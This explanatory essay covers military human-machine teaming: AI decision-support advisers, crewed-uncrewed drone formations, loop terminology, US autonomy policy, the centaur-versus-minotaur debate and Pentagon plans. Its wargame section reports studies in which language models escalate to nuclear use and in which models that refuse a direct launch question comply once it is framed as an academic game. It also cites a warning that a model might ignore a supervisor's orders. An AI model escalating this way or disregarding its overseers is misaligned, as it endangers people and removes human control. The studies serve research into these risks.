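# Human-machine teaming in military operations: AI advisers, drone formations and who decides

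## Two ways of pairing people with military AI

In human-machine teaming, people and systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) share a military task. Armed forces do this in two main ways. In one, software advises a commander or the commander's staff. In the other, uncrewed vehicles operate alongside crewed ones under a person's direction. Two imagined scenes show the difference.

A staff officer in an operations centre is looking at a satellite image of a mobile missile launcher at the edge of a wood. Her screen ranks three ways of striking it: a jet already in the air, a rocket battery forty kilometres away, and an armed drone that would take half an hour to arrive. For each option, it shows an arrival time, the munitions required and an estimate of the danger to people nearby. She can recommend any of the options to her commander, alter one or reject them all, and no strike goes ahead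 until someone orders it.

A fighter pilot is flying off a defended coast, with an uncrewed aircraft some distance ahead. He marks a stretch of shoreline on a display and tells the drone to search it for air-defence radars. The drone's software plans a route, flies it, points the sensors and sends back what they pick up. If the route is bad, the drone may be well along it before the pilot notices.

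The officer is working with an AI adviser, which military writers usually call a decision support system. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* describes such systems as software that uses AI tools to take in, generate, share and act upon information. Its example is the Maven Smart System, which US military headquarters around the world now use. Decision support systems typically produce analyses of intelligence, recommended targets and ranked courses of action, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*. A course of action is a candidate plan that assigns forces, timing and routes to a task. The US Air Force wants AI to generate such plans for commanders facing a threat, Executive Gov reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*.

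The pilot is part of a crewed-uncrewed formation (older texts say manned-unmanned teaming). The best-known form is the "loyal wingman". *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) describes it as one pilot directing a handful of relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire. The US Air Force is building its own version, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Formations also exist on the ground and at sea. The US Marine Corps, for instance, has experimented with a legged robot that carries food and water and follows a person across rough terrain.

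An AI adviser produces information, which a person has to turn into an order before it affects the enemy, whereas a drone in a formation moves, senses, jams and perhaps launches a missile. An adviser's error therefore has to get past a person before it can do harm, although it may do so quite easily, while a drone's error can do harm before anyone has a chance to catch it.

### How far the word "teaming" stretches

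Writers disagree about whether both scenes show human-machine teaming. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, keep the term for tasks in physical space and use "human-machine collaboration" for cognitive tasks, especially decision-making, so they would say the pilot is teaming and the officer is collaborating. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When*, also have soldiers and robots in mind. Nurkin and Siegel, however, want the Pentagon to extend the term to software with no physical form, arguing that the overwhelming majority of human interactions with AI agents are of that kind.

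The broad usage seems better, and a test that Kaushal and colleagues themselves propose supports it. They distinguish teaming by a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. A drone that classifies targets without direct intervention can change what its operator does next, while the operator's rules limit what the drone does. An artillery piece fails the test because its crew can predict what it will do, and it generates no information of its own that they must take into account. A ranked list of strike options passes about as well as a drone does.

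In his preface to the study with Rickli and Mantellassi, Quentin Ladetto observes that a team usually means people who share a goal and feel solidarity with one another, and he asks whether "interaction" or simply "use" would fit a machine better. Kaushal and colleagues base their idea of teaming more on interdependence than on solidarity. They use interdependence to distinguish teaming from full autonomy, where people only design and start the system.

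### From finding a target to assessing the strike

US forces divide an attack on a target that appears at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers and engineers often call this sequence the kill chain. Finding means detecting something that may be a target. Fixing means establishing what it is and exactly where it is, and tracking means following it as it moves. In the target step, someone decides whether to attack and with what, and checks the plan against the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may fire). Engaging is the attack itself. Assessing means working out what the attack did and whether to repeat it.

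The table carries the two scenes through all six steps, with one change: the pilot's drone now has a missile.

| Step | With an AI adviser | In a crewed-uncrewed formation |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Software scans images and signals and flags a possible launcher. Staff decide where to look and which flags deserve attention. | The pilot sets the search area. The drone flies it and picks up a radar. |
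| Fix | Software compares sources and gives a position. An analyst confirms what the object is. | The drone classifies the radar and sends its position. The pilot judges whether the label is right. |
| Track | Software follows the object from one sensor to the next. Staff assign the sensors. | The drone manoeuvres to keep the radar in view. The pilot decides whether that is worth the drone's time. |
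| Target | Software ranks targets, weapons and plans. The commander picks one or none. | Software may suggest an angle of attack. The pilot selects the target, or asks a headquarters for permission. |
| Engage | Software may pass the order on. The crew of a separate weapon fires. | The pilot authorises the shot. The drone flies the attack and releases the missile. |
| Assess | Software compares images from before and after. An officer judges the damage. | The drone takes another look. The pilot decides whether to send it back. |

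This is one plausible division of labour, and armed forces can divide the work differently. The machine's role in the early steps is the least speculative part. Nurkin and Siegel's list of uses for human-machine teaming includes finding, fixing and tracking targets, ranking them, and recommending a weapon for each. They cite Project Maven, a US programme whose algorithms detect, tag and trace objects in imagery so that analysts can decide where to focus.

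A person decides at the fourth step, but on material from the first three. The officer with three options on her screen is choosing how to strike a launcher that software flagged. If the software missed a second launcher under the trees, she will get no option for striking it. Likewise, the pilot can judge only the radars that his drone's sensors detected.

The arrangements differ most at the fifth step. An adviser carries no weapon, so an aircrew or a rocket battery has to act on the order, which puts at least one more group of people between the recommendation and the strike. In a formation, the machine that found the target may also fire on it. The pilot may then have to confirm the target, check the rules and authorise the shot alone while flying an aircraft, whereas a headquarters divides those tasks among several people.

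### In, on and out of the loop

The human's role is usually described by its position relative to a "loop" of decisions. A person in the loop must approve each action before the machine takes it. A person on the loop watches the machine act and can stop it. With people out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is active.

Suppose the pilot's drone has found a radar. With the pilot in the loop, the drone doesn't fire until he approves. With the pilot on the loop, it attacks unless he calls it off. With the pilot out of the loop, the drone hunts for radars along the coast with no link to him. The Israeli Harpy drone, an example of this last case, could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts it as arguably an autonomous weapon under today's US definition.

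These positions apply to individual actions, so a person can hold several with the same machine. The pilot in the second scene is on the loop for navigation, since he can recall the drone but does not approve each turn, and he may well be in the loop for firing. Saying that an aircraft has "a human in the loop" therefore doesn't specify which actions that covers.

US policy sorts weapons differently, by who selects the target. The definitions stand in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which the White House in 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update:

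- A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that also allows operators to step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

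Just Security matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one, but calls the first match rough because a semi-autonomous weapon can do a great deal alone. It may find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot, as long as the operator controls which targets it engages. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which the crew may be unable to recall, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker detects only the chosen target when it switches on. "Autonomous" in the US sense doesn't mean "out of the loop" either, since an autonomous weapon may have a supervisor who can stop it.

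Much then depends on what counts as a specific target group. The Department of Defense gives as examples a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous when ordered to attack a particular formation of tanks, but autonomous when ordered to attack any tank of a given model.

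All these categories apply only to weapons, so they do not cover the officer's ranking software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object to this gap because such software shapes lethal decisions too. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous, so the categories do not cover the pilot's drone when it carries only sensors.

The category also depends on how a force chooses to use a weapon. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security concludes from this account that users operate what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. Outsiders can find it very hard to tell which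 way a weapon was used. A 2021 United Nations report said that the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, may have been used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts called that full autonomy, but the manufacturer disputes the description and says a human operator performs the drone's precision strikes.

### Four meanings of "a human decides"

Officials often assure people that a human decides, and this can be true in at least four ways. An example from Just Security, with some details added here, illustrates this. A brigade launches a swarm of armed drones against a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier.

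The commander may decide by choosing the target. She looks at the reconnaissance picture, picks out an enemy formation and sends the drones to destroy it. They navigate to it and attack without further input from her. Under the US definitions, the drones are semi-autonomous. Her decision is based on the original picture, and the situation may have changed by the time they arrive.

She may instead decide by approving the shot. Each drone transmits what its camera shows and holds fire until she consents. This is also semi-autonomous, and her information is far more recent, but software may have picked out the tank on her screen. By consenting, she still selects the target in the US sense, whether she studied the image for a minute or glanced at it.

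A third way is for the commander to set the area and the rules beforehand. For example, she draws a box on the map, allows the drones one hour inside it and restricts them to tanks. She never sees the individual vehicles they hit. The drones are now autonomous weapons, because she has chosen only a class of target, "tanks in this box". US policy still requires such a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

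The operator may instead hold a veto. The drones work through the same area while she watches a feed, and each attack goes ahead unless she calls it off. Drones used this way are operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The veto is useful only to the extent that she has the time and information to use it.

One of the four can turn into another during a single mission. In Just Security's version, the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives, so the formation the commander chose no longer exists. If the drones look for the individual tanks that belonged to it, she can claim to have selected them, but the drones' software has to identify them. Her choice of target has become something close to setting an area and a rule. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may carry on, and if it then hits something unlawfully, it is unclear how far the officer who approved the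 original target is responsible.

Officials rarely specify which meaning they intend. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, unpublished US targeting doctrine from April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and envisions later systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". This would usually be called a move from "in the loop", where a human approves actions, to "on the loop", where a human can veto them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The claim about targets is fairly definite, but the meaning of the first claim depends on which decisions count as critical and on whether the human makes them by choosing, approving, setting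 limits or watching.

### When an adviser feeds a formation

Kaushal and colleagues expect the most advanced applications to combine both kinds of pairing. The officer and the pilot from the opening scenes, for example, could be working on the same operation. Software at headquarters compares a week of intercepted signals and recommends searching one stretch of coast. The officer agrees, the order goes out, and the pilot marks that stretch for his drone. The drone sends what it detects back to headquarters, where the software moves a newly found radar to the top of its target list and proposes that the drone, which is already nearby, strike it. The officer accepts the proposal and the pilot authorises the shot. Both people have made a decision about a target that one machine found and another ranked. The US weapon definitions cover only the armed drone in this chain.

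## Why Western militaries want AI to assist commanders, not replace them

Western officials usually describe military AI as an aid to commanders, and much of their vocabulary comes from Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017. Work put human-machine teaming at the centre of his Third Offset strategy. The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's strengths, such as larger numbers. The United States relied on nuclear weapons for this in the 1950s, and on precision weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. By the 2010s China and Russia had precision weapons too, and Work was looking for a new lead.

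Work presented the idea to a European audience in London in September 2015, saying the strategy would rest on "increased human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming" (Defense News, *Human machine collaboration could be key to offset strategy*, 2015). The two terms correspond roughly to AI advisers and crewed-uncrewed formations. Eight months later he called the strategy "really kind of simple at its core" and described it as a hypothesis that advances in AI and autonomy would bring a new era of both collaboration and combat-teaming (DSIAC, *DOD's Third Offset Strategy*, 2016). He told Eliason in *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (2017) that he wanted the strategy to restore the overall US deterrent position and so make a major war between large powers less likely.

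The centaur, the image that stuck, came from chess. In a speech reported in Freedberg's *Centaur Army* (2015), Work recalled how the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov went on to promote a form of chess in which people play with computers as partners, and players called such a pair a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature of myth. In 2005 two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament whose entrants included grandmasters with their own machines. Jason Matheny, then head of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, goes further in Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015) and claims that a mediocre player with a mediocre program can beat any grandmaster and any top chess computer. The centaur also appealed to the Pentagon because, as Freedberg put it, China could not simply copy or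 steal the American advantage in people.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry*, Robert Work told a 2016 air force conference that all the Pentagon's efforts in this area aimed to enhance and accelerate human control of forces. He also assured the audience that nobody was building Skynet, the machine intelligence of the *Terminator* films. But accelerating human control can conflict with enhancing it, because a faster battle leaves a person less time to decide.

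US allies adopted similar language. In 2018 the British Ministry of Defence published *Human-Machine Teaming*, a concept note about finding the best mix of crewed and uncrewed platforms and of human and machine thinking. Its 2022 policy on AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO's defence ministers agreed principles in 2021 that include clear human responsibility for military AI and the ability to switch a system off. The Australian Army's 2018 strategy for robotic and autonomous systems lists human-machine teaming as a way of generating mass, a natural concern for a small army that has to defend a continent. None of these texts rules out autonomous weapons or proposes putting a machine in command.

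### Testing the reasons for human command

The legal reason is that the law of war places duties on people. Investigators can question a commander about an unlawful strike and a court can punish her, but a program can't be questioned or punished in any comparable way. This is a good argument for holding a person responsible, but that person need not have made the decision in question. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, published in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect that the law will eventually assign responsibility for an AI's decisions to a human further up the chain of command. A state could do that and still let the AI make many of the decisions.

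Command culture is probably a stronger influence on this preference than official papers suggest. In the podcast debate *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (Scharre and Sparrow, 2023), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, says that decisions about the use of force are the essence of the military profession. Some of the most conservative people he has met on autonomy are officers who don't want to give up their tasks, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes out of stubbornness. He compares them to cavalry officers faced with the tank and to sailors who resisted steam because they worked in the rigging, not the engine room. In those cases, professional identity slowed the adoption of machines that turned out to be better. Culture therefore helps explain the preference but does little to justify it. It still matters in practice, since, as Sparrow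 asks in the same debate, why would anyone enlist to be "fodder for the machines"?

Alliance politics gives Western militaries another reason to keep commanders in charge. Allies share intelligence and place troops under one another's officers, so each government has to be able to tell its public and lawyers how a partner's software contributes to a strike. A common promise of human responsibility makes that easier, and it is loose enough for members to keep quite different practices. Alliance politics explains the similar wording across Western documents better than it explains why militaries want AI to assist commanders.

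Many advocates of teaming argue mainly that machines have weak judgment. Scharre coined the term "centaur warfighting" in 2016. According to Sparrow and Henschke's summary of his case, machines are better at processing large amounts of data, reacting fast and striking precisely, while people cope better with complex or unexpected situations and with moral choices. His model is C-RAM, a US gun system in which radar and computers aim a rapid-firing cannon at incoming rockets and mortar rounds. C-RAM can find and destroy them unaided, but under US doctrine a person authorises each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

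The argument that commanders are needed because machines do some things badly depends on the task, and has to be checked again with each new generation of machines. In some engagements every tank, submarine or fighter in an area may be a lawful target, and Sparrow and Henschke think existing AI can tell such objects from civilian ones. Mixed teams of humans and machines were once the best chess players, but Scharre concedes in his debate with Sparrow that this period is over and that a human partner now "just gets in the way". Kasparov has moved to what he calls a shepherd model, in which the person chooses the right program for a job and leaves it to play. Unlike war, chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, so a commander still has more to contribute than a grandmaster does.

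The remaining reason is that uncrewed aircraft promise more sensors and missiles in the air without more crews, which matters because crewed aircraft are expensive and pilots take years to train. In Ukraine, drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Nurkin and Siegel add savings in logistics, maintenance and office work, which free people for more valuable tasks. These are reasons to buy machines, but they don't show that people should command them. They may even count against close human control, since the saving comes from having fewer people per machine.

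### Is China different?

Chinese military writers call the coming form of war "intelligentized", meaning that AI will pervade it as networks and data pervaded the "informatized" war before it. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. Some officers have gone further. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military writing, highlighted one who predicted that human minds would eventually be unable to keep up with combat and would have to hand most decisions to machines. Western readers often cite such passages as evidence that China will accept machine command where democracies refuse it.

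The best-known Chinese experiment gives that reading only partial support. In June 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at a college of China's National Defence University had built an AI commander with supreme authority over virtual forces in large computer war games, partly because senior officers were rarely free to play the role. The newspaper said the AI was confined to the laboratory because of the rule that the Communist Party commands the armed forces. A party that worries about its generals' loyalty also has its own reasons to distrust a machine it can't hold accountable. China is also among the seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

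On this evidence, China and the West differ mainly in rhetoric and motive. Chinese authors write more freely about machines overtaking human thought, and Western governments write more about responsibility and law, but both sides officially keep people in command and are building software to advise them. Their political systems could still lead them to use AI differently. An army that distrusts its junior officers might use it to concentrate decisions at the top, while one that encourages initiative might give AI advisers to company commanders. Outsiders can see doctrine, exhibitions and journal articles much more easily than how a Chinese or American headquarters uses its software day to day.

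### The minotaur

Sparrow and Henschke argue that the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body, is a more accurate picture of future human-machine teams than the centaur, which has a human head on a horse's body. In many of these teams, they expect AI to do the thinking and people to do the physical work.

The founders of AI research expected chess and mathematics to be hard to automate and seeing, walking and handling objects to be easy. Roughly the opposite proved true, and AI has since advanced faster than robotics. If machines can replace people more readily in planning than in digging, loading and climbing, a force that automates wherever it can will automate planning first.

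Algorithms already direct people in some civilian jobs. In Amazon's warehouses, they determine which goods to ship and where to store them, and handheld devices show workers what to fetch. Workers could not find the goods without the software, because it assigns them to whatever locations will save time. Long-haul truck drivers increasingly follow routes that algorithms assign, while sensors report their speed and driving.

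Sparrow and Henschke think military writers have missed this because they draw their examples from the air. A drone meets few obstacles in flight and doesn't have to pick anything up, whereas a robot on land has to deal with mud, snow, forests and rubble. No robot can yet lay a gun battery, build a defensive position or clear a house as soldiers do. Warships likewise need people to load weapons and service engines. Yet software can already combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to identify targets faster than any staff. If the staff officer in the opening scene routinely accepts the software's first option, the rocket battery's crew are hauling rockets and firing them at a target that a machine picked.

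AI could come to direct soldiers without anyone ordering that change. The US Army has wanted headsets that overlay tactical data on a soldier's view, and has asked industry about adding target detection and an "AI-enabled digital battlefield assistant". Formally, the software would only advise. But people tend to defer to a system that is usually right, and this one's sensors would gather more information than the soldier's eyes. A soldier who overruled it might endanger his squad. Sparrow and Henschke argue that such advice eventually acquires the force of an order. They suspect this has already happened with C-RAM, because its operator is unlikely to contradict the machine. They therefore think that C-RAM, Scharre's model example of a centaur, is probably a minotaur, with the machine in charge.

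Competition pushes the same way. If software shortens the time from seeing a target to hitting it, the side that waits for human judgment loses engagements. Taken to its extreme, this argument leads to an AI general. Sparrow and Henschke say that this isn't yet feasible, because today's simulations represent weapons, terrain and populations too poorly to train one. They think that with accurate simulations, the techniques that mastered other games might also master war.

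Sparrow and Henschke also make a moral case for the minotaur. Faster and more accurate targeting would kill fewer friendly troops, and a country fighting a just war has good reason to field the force most likely to win. One objection draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, which a machine incapable of respect seems bound to violate. Another comes from republican political philosophy, which holds that a free citizen shouldn't live under arbitrary power. A machine that cannot give or weigh reasons can only exercise power arbitrarily. Sparrow and Henschke take both objections seriously but find it hard to state either in a way that wouldn't also condemn human generals, who send soldiers to their deaths for larger purposes and seldom explain themselves. They also challenge critics who reject machine command but accept autonomous weapons, because it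 is hard to see why a machine should be allowed to kill a soldier but not to give one orders.

### Replies to the minotaur

Scharre accepts much of the description but disputes that it is inevitable. In the debate with Sparrow, he says that some tasks should stay with people even if machines do them better, and that a society can decide which. China and the United States, for example, have the same facial recognition technology but use it very differently. This is a fair answer to technological determinism but a weaker one to the argument from competition. A government can regulate cameras without fearing defeat by a rival's cameras, but an army that refuses AI targeting has to consider what its enemy has chosen.

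Scharre also doubts that armed forces will adopt AI quickly. It was officially the top priority of Mark Esper, a former US defence secretary, but Scharre said in 2023 that it made up about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. He expects officers to value some of AI's skills far more than others. In computer games, AI is nearly unbeatable at small-unit tactics, which reward speed and precision, and armed forces will readily see the use of that. In chess and Go, it also makes opening moves that human experts understand only much later. A general given a plan like that would have to trust it blindly or reject it.

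Sparrow has found the same caution among enthusiasts. When people told him that AI would outperform humans, he asked whether they would build the next class of submarines with no room for a crew, and few said yes. He says no state should start a war because a machine chose the moment. He also worries that human generals who no longer command will lose the skills they need to take over if the machines fail. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Lushenko and Sparrow, Henschke raises the further problem of what machine command would do to a force's legitimacy.

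Specifying the level of command resolves much of the disagreement. Sparrow and Henschke admit that their contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is overdrawn and that the same force can look like either. A squad that follows an AI's directions is a minotaur, but its company is a centaur if an officer sets the AI's task and can withdraw it. Western policymakers can therefore be sincere about human command at the top while a growing number of soldiers carry out what software proposes. Their argument is most convincing for air defence and for matching weapons to targets, where events move fast and success is easy to measure. It is weakest for campaigns, where the commander also has to decide what would count as success. Their premise about robots may also need revision, since it rests on the state of the technology in 2023.

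### What happens when language models play at war

Since 2024 researchers have tested machine judgment by giving simulated crises to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In an early study, now mainly of historical interest, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play invented nations through scenarios involving invasions and cyberattacks (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed a statistically significant initial escalation and most produced rare outbursts of violent or nuclear action, although peaceful moves remained more common. It also reports similar results from 2025 for twelve later models. Jensen and colleagues add that the escalations in Rivera's games were sudden and followed no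 reliable pattern.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that the models' responses can be more aggressive and that they shift when the scenario changes.

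Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran the most detailed of the newer experiments. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

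At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and the models differed widely:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
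| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

(The wins are against other models. The percentages are shares of each model's games and include those against itself.)

The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest move was a return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

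The result on deadlines matters most to anyone buying an AI adviser. Without a time limit, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game against another model. When it faced defeat by a fixed turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won most of them. A buyer who had tested it only in open-ended scenarios would have judged it safe, perhaps too passive. Payne suspects that safety training sets a high threshold for escalation which time pressure can overcome, but he cannot prove this without details of how OpenAI trained the model. He also could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them.

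Some of the violence came from the rules. To imitate accidents and unauthorised acts, the program occasionally raised a nuclear-level choice by up to three steps and told only the side that had made it. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, and only Gemini chose one deliberately. The scoring also rewarded escalation, since the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded ground therefore moved closer to losing, and the game had no allies, voters or dead citizens to give it a reason for restraint. Payne responds to a related worry, that the Cold War setting primed the models, by noting that each model played very differently in the same setting. This shows that the models differ, but not how often any of them would escalate under different scoring.

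In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the company Scale AI took almost the opposite approach. Their 151 short scenarios have no opponent and no score. In each, a model recommends one course of action from a fixed list. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the options range from no escalation, through threatening and using conventional force, to threatening and using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording and put every prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

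The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23% for GLM, from China's Zhipu. Most of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three chose them more often when added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike.

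The gap between the 1.9% and 95% figures comes partly from how they were counted. One of Payne's games contained about 31 decisions, and if each carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used at least once in about 45% of games. The scoring, the accidents and the momentum of a long crisis presumably account for much of the rest. So a recommendation that is rare in a single consultation can become quite likely over a campaign in which staff consult the software every few hours.

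The models' inconsistency is the more useful finding for a commander. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer all five times in just 43% of cases. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models an identical history of nine rounds between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and asked for the tenth move. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. Several had refused to answer a direct question about launching, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal in a safety test is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do in a planning tool.

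None of these experiments tested a model as an adviser working among sceptical staff. Payne's models played heads of state, and Jensen's answered multiple-choice questions, a format his team says it did not intend to represent real use. Payne's tournament, unlike *Human vs. Machine*, had no human players for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. History can only partly fill that gap. Payne notes that no great-power crisis has led to nuclear use, but the record covers only 80 years and may partly reflect luck. The nuclear scenarios are also very different from ranking strike options against a missile launcher, a task in which an adviser might be predictable and reliable.

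Simulated crises can show that a model's advice changes with the deadline, the language or a rerun, and that two products on the market would advise the same commander differently. These findings support the Western worry that AI judgment is brittle. They also cast some doubt on the Western remedy of leaving decisions to a human commander, who sees one answer and not the others the software might have given. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also warns that a model might ignore a supervisor's orders if its reasoning favours a nuclear strike. Software that can only advise cannot launch one, which is a good reason to limit it to that role.

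### Is the preference weakening?

The Pentagon's tone has changed since Work's day. In a January 2026 memorandum, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, directed the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, meaning systems that may not do what their users intend. One of the memorandum's leading projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain. Work had presented AI as a way to strengthen the people who command, whereas Hegseth starts from the technology and asks the organisation to adapt to it. Someone must still make the decisions that these agents support, so the change of emphasis falls well short of a transfer of command. The 2026 order to revise Directive 3000.09 and the unpublished targeting doctrine described by Bloomberg,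 which includes later systems that act under human monitoring, are more concrete signs of the same shift.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The plan is mainly about buying and fielding machines, although the name suggests that they will be in charge. According to The Straits Times, Hegseth said that the pace of war was outrunning "the process to support it" and that the United States needed quantity as well as quality. In November the leaders of his planning effort, Project Agincourt, described the command's mission as building and sustaining cheap uncrewed forces at scale and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that fighting should cost the enemy more than it costs the United States. Their statement, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), doesn't mention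 who decides on the use of force.

The command does not exist yet. Project Agincourt calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and for a first operating capability by 1 October. Vincent writes that a new command of this kind must be authorised in law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig disagrees in part. It says the president can establish the command under existing powers if he notifies Congress, but the special budget and purchasing authorities that Hegseth wants may need legislation, and the Senate would have to confirm the commander. Its *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) also describes a Senate committee's bill for a similar command with more limited purchasing authority.

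So far the services are fitting the new machines into existing formations. Greenberg Traurig reports that the US Army's orders of 1 October call for autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and breaching equipment by fiscal year 2028, and also list manned-unmanned teaming. Project Agincourt's leaders have told the services to expect direction on career fields for robotics specialists, which suggests they don't plan to do without people. If the command delivers as many drones as Hegseth wants, the services will have to train many more operators or give each one more machines to supervise, and the mission statement leaves that choice open.

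## How an AI adviser turns data into a recommendation

The staff officer with the missile launcher on her screen sees three ranked options for striking it. Several pieces of software have already processed the data behind those options, and each could have introduced an error. CSET divides the work of a system like hers into six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface. The functions overlap in practice because the system takes in new data continuously, but the data about the launcher passes through all six.

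### From satellite image to fire order

Ingesting data means collecting many kinds of it and connecting them in one constantly updated knowledge base. The AI adviser takes in a satellite image of the wood, along with intercepted signals, weather reports and the positions of friendly units. Some systems also take in social media posts and military chat. The adviser then produces an entry that labels an object at a certain place as a probable launcher and links it to other reports about that place.

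An image classifier learns from labelled examples, then gives each new image a label and a confidence score. It fails when the battlefield doesn't look like the examples. A classifier that learned from European or winter images may miss tanks in a desert, and one that learned from sharp images may do badly with blurred ones. The confidence score doesn't reliably warn of these errors, because a classifier can be wrong with high confidence.

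Missing data about a force's own units causes more mundane but equally serious failures. CSET imagines a target that requires four long-range cruise missiles. A squadron has two F-35s that can carry two each, and two pilots to fly them. Unless the knowledge base includes the pilots' qualifications, the software can't determine whether they may use that missile, and someone has to ask the squadron.

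The generate function uses the knowledge base to produce information for a particular user. An air defender gets a list of approaching aircraft and the units that could intercept them, while a supply planner gets a list of the units likely to run out of ammunition. The officer gets her three strike options. Software ranks these largely by optimisation, searching the possible pairings of weapon and target for those that score best on measures such as time and risk, within limits such as range and fuel.

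An optimiser solves the problem its designers specified, using the data it has. If the knowledge base lists the rocket battery as loaded, but the battery fired its last rockets an hour ago, the software may still rank it first even though the arithmetic is correct. This could easily happen, since the US Army's routine supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

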